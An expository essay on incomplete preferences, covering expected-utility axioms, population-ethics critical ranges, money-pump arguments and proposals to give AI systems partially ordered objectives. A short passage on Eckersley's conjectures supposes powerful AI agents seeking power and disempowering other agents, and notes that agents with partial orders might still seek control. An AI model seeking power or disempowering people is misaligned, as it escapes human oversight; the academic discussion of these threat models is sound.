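# Incomplete preferences as an alternative to totally ordered AI objectives

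## What it means for preferences to be incomplete

An agent has incomplete preferences when there are two options that it neither ranks nor regards as tied. Most formal accounts of an AI system's objective rule this out by assumption. There is some reason to allow it, because many people feel that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad, and that feeling seems to require unranked pairs. However, a capable agent's preferences might not stay incomplete for long.

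The assumption is much older than AI. It belongs to expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944 as an account of rational choice under risk. Their agent chooses among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes (a sure outcome counts as a lottery too). They asked four things of its preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
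- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. Someone who prefers a holiday to a bicycle also prefers a 30% chance of the holiday to a 30% chance of the bicycle.
- Continuity: preferences do not jump. If the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good in its eyes as B.

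These axioms imply that a single utility function describes the agent's preferences. The function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility, meaning the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary. Anyone who accepts the axioms can therefore write an objective as one number per outcome without losing information about the agent's preferences.

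Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. They remarked that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither state a preference between two options nor call them equally desirable, and *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) opens with this remark.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Suppose someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If they were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. But they may still have no preference between pistachio and mint with chips, in which case they were not indifferent between pistachio and plain mint. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) describes preferences with this "mildly sweetened" structure as common.

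An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any improvement to either option creates a preference. If it has a preferential gap, it still lacks a preference after some improvement or worsening of one option. A single gap makes the agent's preferences incomplete, and they then form a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Karni and Vierø make the same distinction using only strict preference. On their definition, an agent is indifferent between two options when it strictly prefers exactly the same alternatives to each. The ice-cream eater prefers mint with chips to mint but not to pistachio, so they are not indifferent between mint and pistachio.

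No single utility function can represent the eater's preferences among these three options. The eater has no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chips, so a utility function would have to assign all three the same utility. But the eater prefers mint with chips to mint, so mint with chips must have higher utility.

Someone with an ordinary utility function who ignores small differences could show the same pattern of preferences, but would violate independence. Suppose mint is worth 0, pistachio 0.75 and mint with chips 1.5, and only differences above 1 produce a preference. The person then prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. A half chance of mint with chips is worth only 0.75 more than a half chance of plain mint, so the preference for chips would disappear when each option is offered as a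 half chance. A preferential gap doesn't require violating independence. One can drop completeness alone and keep the other three axioms, with continuity in a suitable form.

Incomplete preferences can also arise in choices with higher stakes than ice cream. Karni and Vierø imagine a patient choosing between a treatment that should add 20 years at 70% quality of life and one that should add 15 years at 90%. The patient may find it hard to choose, and adding a month to either option would probably not settle the choice.

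*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews a study in which Tversky and colleagues described two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead supplied the missing figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up only 12% of the time. Random variation would not produce such a systematic shift, so it looks as if many people had no settled preference between the programmes. A defender of completeness could reply that people have complete preferences which the wording changes, and the experiment doesn't show whether an ideally rational agent would have incomplete preferences.

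### Aumann's one-way utility

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for agents who cannot compare every pair of options. He thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, described real life inaccurately. But he set completeness apart from the others, writing in a passage that Karni and Vierø quote that "we find it hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint". An agent with cyclic preferences violates transitivity and has judgements that clash with each other, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences may simply have made fewer judgements.

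Aumann kept a single utility function but weakened the conditions it must meet. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred one must have higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, the two must have equal expected utility. But higher expected utility does not imply a preference. In the ice-cream example, mint can have utility 0, mint with chips 1, and pistachio any number. Even if pistachio has utility 5, the eater has no preference between it and mint with chips.

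Someone who has only the function therefore cannot recover the preferences from it. Manolo (2002) raises this objection in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a draft whose title and abstract match those of a paper by the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok. The draft also shows how the one-way function is useful. An agent with incomplete preferences that maximises this function will never choose an option when it prefers another available one. But it will also never choose some of the other options that its preferences allow, and from the outside it behaves like an agent with complete preferences.

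In a correction to the 1962 paper *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that Theorem B was false as stated and that Theorem C needed a corresponding change. Theorem B holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or if one strengthens the paper's "archimedean" assumption, its counterpart of continuity. The error was technical and did not affect the case against completeness, but it shows that a theory without completeness has to rely more on continuity. Manolo adopts a stronger continuity condition than Aumann's. Under this condition, if the agent weakly prefers each lottery in one converging sequence to the corresponding lottery in another, it also weakly prefers the first sequence's limit to the second's. Manolo proves that a one-way utility then exists for lotteries over any compact set of prizes, which includes every finite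 set.

### A set of utilities

Representing incomplete preferences in full requires more than one utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not work out the details. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) does so for agents whose preferences over lotteries on a compact set of prizes satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity. It proves that for any such agent there is a set of utility functions such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first lottery at least as high an expected utility. The preference is strict if at least one function also gives the first lottery a higher expected utility. When the functions disagree about which lottery is better,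 the agent has a gap.

Two functions are enough for the ice cream. Suppose that u₁ gives most weight to richness and u₂ to freshness.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Pistachio | 6 | 2 |
| Mint | 2 | 6 |
| Mint with chips | 3 | 7 |

Mint with chips scores higher than plain mint on both functions, so the agent prefers it. Pistachio scores higher than either kind of mint on u₁ but lower on u₂, so there is a gap between pistachio and each kind of mint. Independence also holds. A coin toss between pistachio and mint with chips has an expected value of 4.5 on both functions, while a toss between pistachio and plain mint has an expected value of 4 on both, so the agent prefers the toss that includes mint with chips. A large enough improvement can close a gap. If the shop improved the mint until it scored 7 on u₁ and 10 on u₂, the agent would prefer it to pistachio.

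Adding a weighted average of u₁ and u₂ to the set would change nothing, because if one lottery has higher expected utility than another under both functions, it also does under every average of them. Each average with positive weights is also one of Aumann's one-way utilities. Equal weights put mint with chips above pistachio, while weighting u₁ three times as heavily as u₂ puts pistachio ahead, 20 to 16. An incomplete preference is therefore compatible with many complete ones, and it gives no basis for choosing among them. The classical theorem is the special case in which the set contains a single function.

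The incompleteness of an agent's preferences can be measured. An agent might prefer a coin toss for $100 or nothing to any sure sum below $35, and prefer any sure sum above $50 to the toss. Karni and Vierø would put the incompleteness of this agent's risk preferences at $15, the width of the range in which it has no preference. Similarly, when an agent has a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single one, they measure the incompleteness of its beliefs by the width of that range.

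### Unmade judgements and incomparable options

The mathematics does not explain why the functions disagree. The philosopher Richard Bradley addresses that question as part of a theory of rationality for agents who lack a definite attitude to some of the prospects they face. *Imprecise Bayesianism* (Bradley 2017) describes such agents as not "maximally opinionated".

Whether preferences can be incomplete depends on what a preference is. Some economists equate preferring A to B with being disposed to choose A over B. Since people always end up choosing something, this definition makes preferences complete almost automatically. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, objects that such preferences could neither explain nor justify a choice, because they would be only the tendency to make it. In a draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, published in 2017, Bradley (2015) proposes a hybrid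 view in which a preference is a judgement that one option is better, all things considered, and this judgement takes the form of a disposition to choose that option. On this view, a person can choose an option without having preferred it.

Bradley then gives two different reasons why rationality does not require completeness. The first is that people often haven't made up their minds and don't need to. Sometimes doing so would even be a mistake, for instance when decisive information is on its way. The second is that some goods may be incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. A person who concludes this about two careers has finished deliberating and has no further judgement to make.

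The distinction between indecision and incomparability matters for what Bradley considers the best argument for completeness. On this argument, nobody needs a view on everything, but it should be possible to extend one's present preferences to a complete and consistent set. If it isn't, forming enough new judgements will eventually produce a contradiction. Bradley finds this persuasive only up to a point, because one could also escape the contradiction by revising an old judgement. The requirement seems a sensible check on someone who is still undecided, but it gives much less reason to fill a gap that reflects real incomparability. Being able to add a ranking consistently is no evidence that the ranking would be correct.

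*Revising incomplete attitudes* models undecided agents with sets of permissible probability and desirability functions, similar to the sets of utilities above, and uses them to distinguish making up one's mind from changing it. In the ice-cream case, an agent that decided that only richness matters would discard u₂, which would close the gaps in its preferences and keep every preference it already had. But an agent that regards richness and freshness as incomparable could have the same table and no reason to discard anything, so one can't tell the two agents apart from the set of functions alone.

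A ranking can also have gaps because the observer knows too little about the person's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that collect a few of a person's stated preferences and rank one option above another only if every model that fits those statements does so. Asking more questions would fill these gaps. Other methods leave gaps that more questions would not fill. One of the paper's examples scores options on three criteria. An option ranks at least as high as a rival if it does at least as well on two of the three, unless the rival beats it by 2 or more points on any criterion. If two options score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), the second does better on two criteria but loses by 2 points on the third, and the first does better on only one, so neither ranks above the other.

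### Choosing without a preference

An agent with incomplete preferences still has to choose, and the usual rule permits any option unless the agent prefers another available option. Given pistachio, mint and mint with chips, the rule permits pistachio or mint with chips but forbids plain mint, because the agent prefers mint with chips. A stricter rule, which Bradley traces to the economist Amartya Sen, requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative. Here it permits nothing, since neither pistachio nor mint with chips is at least as good as the other. Bradley points out that requiring agents to follow the stricter rule amounts to requiring complete preferences. The usual rule requires only that strict preferences never form a cycle. Its weakness, which money-pump arguments rely on, is that over a series of choices it can permit an agent to trade mint with chips for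 pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint.

One way to narrow what the permissive rule allows is for the agent to keep what it has unless it prefers an alternative. It will trade mint for mint with chips, but it will not swap mint for pistachio or pistachio for mint with chips. The outcome therefore depends on which flavor it starts with. This fits a pattern that Karni and Vierø derive for investors, whose holdings respond more sluggishly to price changes the more incomplete their preferences are.

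Choosing at random among permissible options can itself be impermissible, even though it seems even-handed. It does no harm when only pistachio and mint with chips are on offer, but it can be impermissible when the agent is also free to take a compromise for certain. Vanilla, with a score of 5 on both functions, is such a compromise. Nothing beats vanilla, and vanilla beats neither pistachio nor mint with chips, so the permissive rule allows all three. But a coin toss between pistachio and mint with chips is worth 4.5 on both functions, and an even draw among all three is worth about 4.67, so the agent prefers vanilla to either gamble.

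The remaining possibility is to defer the choice, which is observable behaviour. Danan and Ziegelmeyer, as reported by Cailloux and Destercke, count two options as incomparable for a person who would pay a small amount to postpone choosing between them. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since either option will do. Whether the delay is worth paying for depends on why the person lacks a preference. Someone who is waiting for a test result or still thinking may form a preference in the meantime, while someone who has concluded that the options are incomparable will have paid only to face the same choice later.

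## The case for leaving some population comparisons open

One of the main arguments for allowing gaps in a ranking comes from the feeling that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this attitude in 1973 as being "neutral about making happy people". Most people still think it would be bad to create someone whose life was full of suffering, and some think it would be good to create someone with an exceptionally good life. But for a wide range of lives in between, adding a person seems neither good nor bad.

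A lot of ordinary reasoning assumes that adding people is neutral. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, gives the example of road safety. Someone who survives a crash may go on to have descendants, whose combined wellbeing will usually be much larger than the survivor's. Economists who put a value on road safety almost always leave these descendants out, which is hard to justify without assuming neutrality.

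### Why neutral cannot mean equally good

Suppose a number measures how well a person's whole life goes, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for that person. World A contains one person, at 5. World B contains the same person at 5 and a second person at 4. World C is like B, except that the second person is at 6.

Suppose world A contains one person, and worlds B and C each add the same second person, who is better off in C than in B. The first person is equally well off in all three. If both additions are neutral, and a neutral addition leaves the world exactly as good as before, then B is as good as A and A is as good as C, so B is as good as C. But C is better than B, because it is better for the second person and no worse for the first. Broome concludes from a case like this that if neutrality means equal goodness, at most one level of welfare can be neutral, which contradicts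 the intuition that a range of levels is neutral.

We can solve this by treating A as incomparable with both B and C, just as pistachio was incomparable with both plain mint and mint with chips. C can then be better than B.

### Critical ranges

A full theory also has to settle which worlds are incomparable. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, sets out one that starts by subtracting some level c from each person's welfare and adding up the results:

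V_c(X) = Σ (wᵢ − c)

Adding a person raises this value if their welfare is above c and lowers it if their welfare is below c. Critical-range views hold that one world is better than another only if it has the higher value for every c in a given range. The calculation below uses a range from 2 to 8.

| World | Welfare | Value | At c = 2 | At c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 − c | 3 | −3 |
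| B | 5 and 4 | 9 − 2c | 5 | −7 |
| C | 5 and 6 | 11 − 2c | 7 | −5 |

B and C both beat A when c is 2, but A beats both when c is 8, so A is incomparable with each of them. C beats B by 2 at every value of c, because the formula subtracts c twice from both. Each value of c gives one complete ranking, so the range of values works like a set of utility functions.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, distinguish the critical-range view from critical-band utilitarianism, which counts a world as at least as good as another of a different size when it does at least as well for every c in the range. The two views disagree about adding someone at exactly 8, the top of the range. That person adds nothing at c = 8 and something at every lower c, so the critical-band view treats the addition as an improvement, while the critical-range view leaves the worlds incomparable.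 The two views coincide only if the range excludes its endpoints, though many earlier writers took them to be equivalent.

The position of the range matters more. With a range from 2 to 8, adding someone at 1 makes the world worse, even though the life is good for that person. Adding one person at −5 is then better than adding ten people at 1, since the first lowers the value by 7 at c = 2 and the second by 10, and the difference grows as c rises. Population ethicists call this the sadistic conclusion. Extending the range down to 0 avoids it, but Nebel (2015) points out in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* that a weaker version remains, because adding the ten people is still not better than adding the one. Rabinowicz suggests that lives in the neutral range might also be neither better nor worse than non-existence for the people who live them, in which case the ten lives at 1 would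 not be good lives. Rabinowicz develops this idea in *Getting Personal* (2022) and finds that it has worrying implications of its own.

It is also unclear why the worlds should be incomparable. The standard example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and looking after his mother. Patriotism and love are different values, and there may be no exact way to weigh one against the other. Adding a person doesn't seem to involve a conflict of this kind. Rabinowicz answers that one world is better than another only if everyone is required to prefer it. If people may reasonably set different thresholds for when an extra life is welcome, they may reasonably prefer either A or B, and neither is better. Nebel finds this unconvincing, and compares doing better by one critical level to being a better president according to some pundit. Rabinowicz's answer does seem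 incomplete without an account of why several thresholds are permissible.

### Same-number utilitarianism

In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Ralf Bader explains the gaps without a range. He argues that what matters morally is what is good for people, not how much happiness the world contains. On this basis, A can be ranked against B only if existing is better or worse for the second person than never existing. Bader thinks it can't be either, because comparing how well someone's life goes requires two lives, and here there is only one.

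This problem doesn't arise for populations of equal size, even if they contain different people, because an impartial comparison doesn't depend on who the people are. Bader therefore arrives at same-number utilitarianism, on which population X is at least as good as population Y exactly when they contain the same number of people and X has at least as much total welfare. A is incomparable with B and with C, and C is better than B by 11 to 9.

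The two views agree about these three worlds but disagree about adding people whose welfare is extremely high or low. If a person with welfare −100 is added to world A, the critical-range view ranks the result below A, whereas Bader's view leaves the two unranked. Nebel describes Bader's view as a critical band with no upper or lower bound, and reports that Bader uses a separate moral constraint to rule against creating miserable lives.

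### Greedy neutrality

World E contains the first person at 4 and a second person at 6. Compared with A, the first person is worse off, and a new person exists at a neutral level. A bad change and a neutral change should together make a bad change, so E ought to be worse than A.

E is not worse than A. E is better than B, because the second person gains 2 and the first loses only 1, so if A were better than E, it would also be better than B. But A and B are incomparable. The formula gives the same answer, since E's value is 6 at c = 2 and −6 at c = 8, against 3 and −3 for A. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because adding a person can prevent a real loss from making the outcome worse. It can also prevent a gain from making the outcome better. If the first person rises from 5 to 6 and a second person arrives at 4, the result is not better than A.

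With a range from 2 to 8, one extra person at 6 can cancel a loss of up to 4, which is their distance from the bottom of the range. A hundred such people can cancel a loss of 400. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has also proposed training incomplete preferences into AI systems, extends this point in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* to blank lives, which contain nothing good or bad. If such lives fall inside the range, adding enough of them to any population, however good, produces a world that is not better than one full of suffering. Moving the range only changes which lives have this effect.

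Broome's practical example is climate change, which is likely to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year and will also change how many people ever live. The change in population will probably be large, because each extra person may have descendants. If population changes are neutral and greedy, climate change is probably not bad overall. Broome regards this as absurd and gives up the neutral range. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, is more disturbed by what neutrality does to gains. If the range has no upper limit, a future of world peace is plausibly not better than human extinction, even though it would be far better for everyone now alive and the people added would have excellent lives.

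Rabinowicz replies that the greediness objection depends on an ambiguity in "neutral". If a neutral change leaves the value of the world the same, it should not cancel anything. But the original intuition was only that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. The new world is incomparable with the old one, so its value has not stayed the same, and there is no reason to expect the addition to have no effect on the overall comparison. Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's own theory has a similar problem. That theory has a single neutral level, but its location is vague. If it could be anywhere from 2 to 8, it is indeterminate whether E is worse than A.

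This shows that greedy neutrality is consistent, and that Broome's alternative also faces the difficulty. But greedy neutrality gives up much of what made neutrality useful. The economist studying road safety wanted to ignore the descendants, but on Rabinowicz's reading can't, because they may stop a life-saving policy from counting as an improvement.

The objection is stronger against Bader's view, on which a single extra person can cancel a loss of any size. If the first person is at −1,000 and the second at 6, the result is still incomparable with A, whereas the critical-range view ranks it far below A. Rabinowicz's reply helps less here because it defends additions that count for something and can be outweighed, while on Bader's view any difference in numbers rules out comparison. Bader could answer that nothing has been cancelled, because the theory never weighed the loss against the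 addition. But a decision-maker using the ranking would still have no reason to avoid the world with the loss.

Nebel argues that Bader's extra moral rules don't solve this. Suppose we must choose between a world of ten billion excellent lives and a world where those people and 90 billion others suffer agony for fifty years so that many more people can have lives barely worth living. According to Nebel, Bader's theory permits the second choice if the number of additional people is large enough, because the constraint against creating miserable lives can be overridden when others benefit enough.

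Both views may also leave too few gaps elsewhere, since they rank every pair of populations of the same size. Thornley asks us to compare a turbulent life of soaring highs and crushing lows with a drab one of Muzak and potatoes. Adding ketchup improves the drab life but may not settle which life is better. Thornley instead makes the exchange rates between goods and bads imprecise, so that the gaps come from conflicts within lives and not from numbers alone.

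### Eckersley's argument against total orders

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have totally ordered objectives. Medical decision support and autonomous weapons are among the examples. The argument starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no complete ranking of populations can meet certain sets of plausible conditions. One of the theorems uses four conditions, which lead to a cycle among four worlds:

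- W₁ is a population in which everyone is at 100. In W₂ the same people are at 101 and there is also a huge crowd at 1. Raising everyone's welfare and adding good lives should not make things worse, so W₂ is at least as good as W₁.
- W₃ has as many people as W₂, all at 2. If the crowd is large enough, the gain in equality and the gains to the crowd should make up for the losses to the few, so W₃ is at least as good as W₂.
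- W₄ has the same number of people again, all at 3. Everyone is better off than in W₃, so W₄ is better than W₃.
- Some population with very high welfare should be at least as good as any population with very low welfare, however large. Let W₁ be such a population. Then W₁ is at least as good as W₄.

W₂ is at least as good as W₁, W₃ is at least as good as W₂, W₄ is strictly better than W₃, and W₁ is at least as good as W₄. No transitive ranking can contain all four judgements.

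A partial order can avoid reversing any of these judgements by leaving some of the pairs incomparable. Eckersley calls a constraint "uncertainly satisfied" when it requires one world to be at least as good as another but the ranking leaves the two incomparable. The first theorem is that at least two constraints in the cycle must be uncertainly satisfied. Suppose only one were, for example the one linking W₄ and W₁. The other three would make W₂ at least as good as W₁, W₃ at least as good as W₂, and W₄ at least as good as W₃. By transitivity, W₄ would be at least as good as W₁, so the two would be comparable, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works for any link and for cycles of any length.

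A critical range from 0 to 8 makes W₁ incomparable with the other three worlds, which keep their order. The first condition, as originally worded, then holds because it requires only that the addition not make things worse. But the fourth condition fails, since W₁ is no longer at least as good as W₄.

Eckersley's second theorem covers systems that assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one constraint in a cycle of n constraints, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. In the four-world case, at least one constraint has at least a 25% chance of being violated.

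Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the conditions. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while there is so little agreement about which condition to drop. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a total order, because people's judgements about pairs of worlds contain the same conflict.

Eckersley's main worry is how a system with a partial order would act. The paper lists six possibilities: do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose randomly, search harder for a clearly preferable action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. Eckersley considers none of them ideal, though some may work in particular applications. In population choices, doing nothing also affects who will exist. Treating the options as equally good can't be right as a valuation, because it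 would again make B as good as C.

### Incomparability and uncertainty

Eckersley presents partial orders and probabilities over rankings as two ways to make an objective uncertain. But an agent with a partial order can be certain that two worlds are incomparable, while an agent that assigns probabilities to complete rankings believes that one of them is correct and doesn't know which. Eckersley proves a separate theorem for each case, but the recommendation against total orders covers both.

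Suppose an agent thinks there is a single correct critical level, which is equally likely to be 2 or 8. If it maximises expected value, it can use the average, 5. C then has an expected value of 1, A and E have 0, and B has −1. The agent ranks the worlds in that order, with A and E tied, so its objective is totally ordered even though it is uncertain about ethics. This assumes that the values at different critical levels are on a common scale, which one could dispute. Without a common scale, the agent might go by which world is more likely to be better, but that can produce a cycle. Suppose four rankings are equally likely and each violates a different constraint in the four-world cycle. Every constraint then has a 75% chance of being correct, and following the more likely verdict each time leads back to the start.

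Asking people and doing more research, which are among the actions Eckersley lists, can break the tie only if there is a correct ranking to discover, as with paying to defer a choice. Arrhenius's theorems don't settle whether such a ranking exists, because they are equally compatible with one of their conditions being false.

The paper ends with two conjectures about power-seeking, neither of which Eckersley proves. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower other agents. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless those other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. In support, Eckersley suggests that agents unsure of the right thing to do are more likely to tolerate others, and observes that totalitarian politics has often rested on moral certainty. The theorems about cycles have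 no bearing on either conjecture. An agent with a partial order may still seek power, because it will prefer more control if more control leads to better outcomes on every ranking in its set. The agent that averages over critical levels is a harder case for the second conjecture, because its moral views are uncertain but it pursues a single open-ended objective, like the agents in the first.

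## The case that capable agents will complete their preferences

Suppose an agent prefers world C to world B but doesn't rank world A against either. In a single choice among the three, it can take A or C, but it won't take B, because C is better. Over a series of choices, though, it could swap C for A and then A for B. Philosophers call such a series a money pump, because the agent's preferences permit every step, yet it ends up with something worse than it could have had. Money pumps are the main reason to expect capable agents to complete their preferences, since an agent that keeps losing things it values is not very capable.

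### A money pump with populations

Suppose an agent is planning which of the three worlds to bring about: A (one person at 5), B (5 and 4) or C (5 and 6). The agent currently plans to bring about C, and it knows that it will get two chances to change its mind:

1. It can switch from C to A. It has no preference between them, so it may switch.
2. If it has switched, it can switch again, from A to B. It has no preference here either, so again it may.

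An agent that switches twice brings about B, although it could have kept C.

Gustafsson (2022) analyses a pump with this structure in *Money-Pump Arguments* and doesn't think it is enough. The agent's preferences permit the losing sequence but don't require it, so the agent might just as well stop at A. Gustafsson also thinks a rational agent would see the danger and keep C, since giving it up could lead to B, which is worse, and couldn't lead to anything better.

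This precaution protects the agent here, but Gustafsson constructs a longer pump that exploits it. In a population version, the agent again starts with C and knows it will get four offers in turn. The series ends if it accepts one, and it keeps C if it refuses all four. As before, the critical range runs from 2 to 8.

| Offer | Welfare in the world on offer | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 5 | Accepts |
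| 2 | 5 and 4 (world B) | Either |
| 3 | 5 (world A) | Accepts |
| 4 | 4 | Either |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. One person at 4 is incomparable with C, so at offer 4 the agent might accept or refuse. At offer 3, refusing A could therefore leave it with one person at 4, which is worse than A, and could not lead to anything better than A, so it accepts. Offer 2 is then a choice between B and A, and the agent might take either. At offer 1, refusing could lead to B, which is worse than 5 and 5, and could not lead to anything better. The agent accepts and ends up with 5 and 5, when it could have kept 5 and 6 by refusing every offer.

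Gustafsson's argument relies on several principles. The one critics attack is Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on what it passed up earlier. Another is that preferences that would force a loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. A philosopher can therefore ignore how likely anyone is to make these four offers, but that likelihood matters for predicting how a real AI system will develop, because a loss that almost never happens puts little pressure on the system to change.

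### Coherence theorems and Thornley's policy

Many writers on AI safety have gone further than Gustafsson, claiming that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem show that agents who satisfy certain axioms maximise expected utility, but neither involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness.

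Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that every theorem has assumptions, and gave a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps can't have cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles. Shah then agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he called that sense "pretty weird". He shared the doubts about completeness but said that others had already raised them in different words.

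Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays are among Thornley's targets, replied that a money pump could supply the missing axiom. Whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a losing cycle, as in the two-step pump above, and the agent has no reason to object. Thornley answers that an agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

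An agent with this policy can still switch from C to A. But it will then refuse B, because B is worse than C, which it has already turned down. If C had never been available, the agent could choose freely between A and B.

The policy never makes the agent act against a strict preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. The policy could do so only if the agent had turned down C, the policy now forbade B, and the only other option was one the agent liked even less than B. By transitivity, both remaining options would then be worse than C, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down C.

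It also protects the agent in the longer pump. By offer 4 the agent has turned down A, so it will not accept one person at 4 and keeps C. It therefore no longer has to accept A at offer 3 as a precaution. It won't take B at offer 2 either, because it has already refused 5 and 5. If it refuses the first offer, it will end up with A or C. Neither is worse than 5 and 5, and C is better.

Yudkowsky objected that the complete class theorem doesn't cover a rock either, and wanted to see a powerful agent that the theorem doesn't cover and that still avoids dominated strategies. Thornley replied that one can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and that an arbitrarily powerful agent could have a gap in its preferences and follow the policy. This answers the logical point, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build such an agent or that training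 would tend to produce one.

### The contract argument

Even if an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses, it might gain by closing those gaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) make this argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, with Thornley's proposal for AI systems in mind. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued the opposite, using the example of an agent that trades its pizza only for one it prefers. This agent avoids the two-step pump because it never trades across a gap.

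In the new example, John and David share a pizza and each can veto a trade. Together they form one agent with incomplete preferences, which prefers one topping to another only when both of them do.

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell propose that each give up his veto in exchange for the other doing the same.

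Simply trading away both vetoes could be unfair. Suppose John and David start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and then get one chance to swap mushroom for anchovy followed by one chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, David expects 2 and John 1.5. If both give up their vetoes, they always end up with pepperoni, which raises John to 3 but leaves David at 2. So they randomise, with John giving up his veto for certain and a coin toss deciding whether David gives up his. They now get anchovy half the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. David expects 2.5 and John 2.

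The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. One can choose the probabilities so that the third option comes up as often as before, while the better option sometimes replaces the worse. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with this pattern are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to commit to more complete ones. Preferences without this pattern already fit a utility function.

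The same argument applies to the three worlds. Let one subagent use a critical level of 2 and the other a critical level of 8. Both prefer C to B. The subagent at 2 vetoes moving from B to A, and the subagent at 8 vetoes moving from A to C. If each gives up its veto in return for the other doing the same, the combined agent ranks C above A and A above B, as would an agent using the average critical level of 5. It now treats adding someone at 6 as an improvement and adding someone at 4 as a harm. If capable agents do this, a designer who gave an AI system neutral preferences about adding people could not count on those preferences lasting.

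Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as intuitive, not rigorous, and list several weak points. If the subagents disagree about which trades are likely, they may not find probabilities that suit both, and their bargaining could also break down. The subagents also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this odd combination could still arise if a designer or a training process shaped the preferences of a short-sighted agent. If the subagents always looked ahead, the value of holding a pizza would depend on what they could later trade it for, and the contract would have to cover whole policies.

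The short-sightedness matters because, in the pizza example above, an agent that plans ahead can do just as well without a contract. If it starts with mushroom, it makes both swaps and gets pepperoni. If it starts with anchovy, it keeps the anchovy. David expects 2.5 and John 2, the same as with the coin toss. Yet the agent has not ranked anchovy against pepperoni, since it gives up anchovy for pepperoni in one case and not in the other. Completing the preferences is therefore only one way to get the gain, and planning ahead is another.

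### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen (2023) turns this reply into a formal result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point it discards any open plan that is worse than another open plan, and any that it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. It then avoids any remaining plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point, and may choose freely among the rest.

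An agent that has switched from C to A finds both A and B acceptable if it considers only the options still available. If it also considers the options it passed up, it rules out B, because the plan leading to C was better. Like Thornley's policy, this rule only breaks ties, so the agent never chooses against its preferences.

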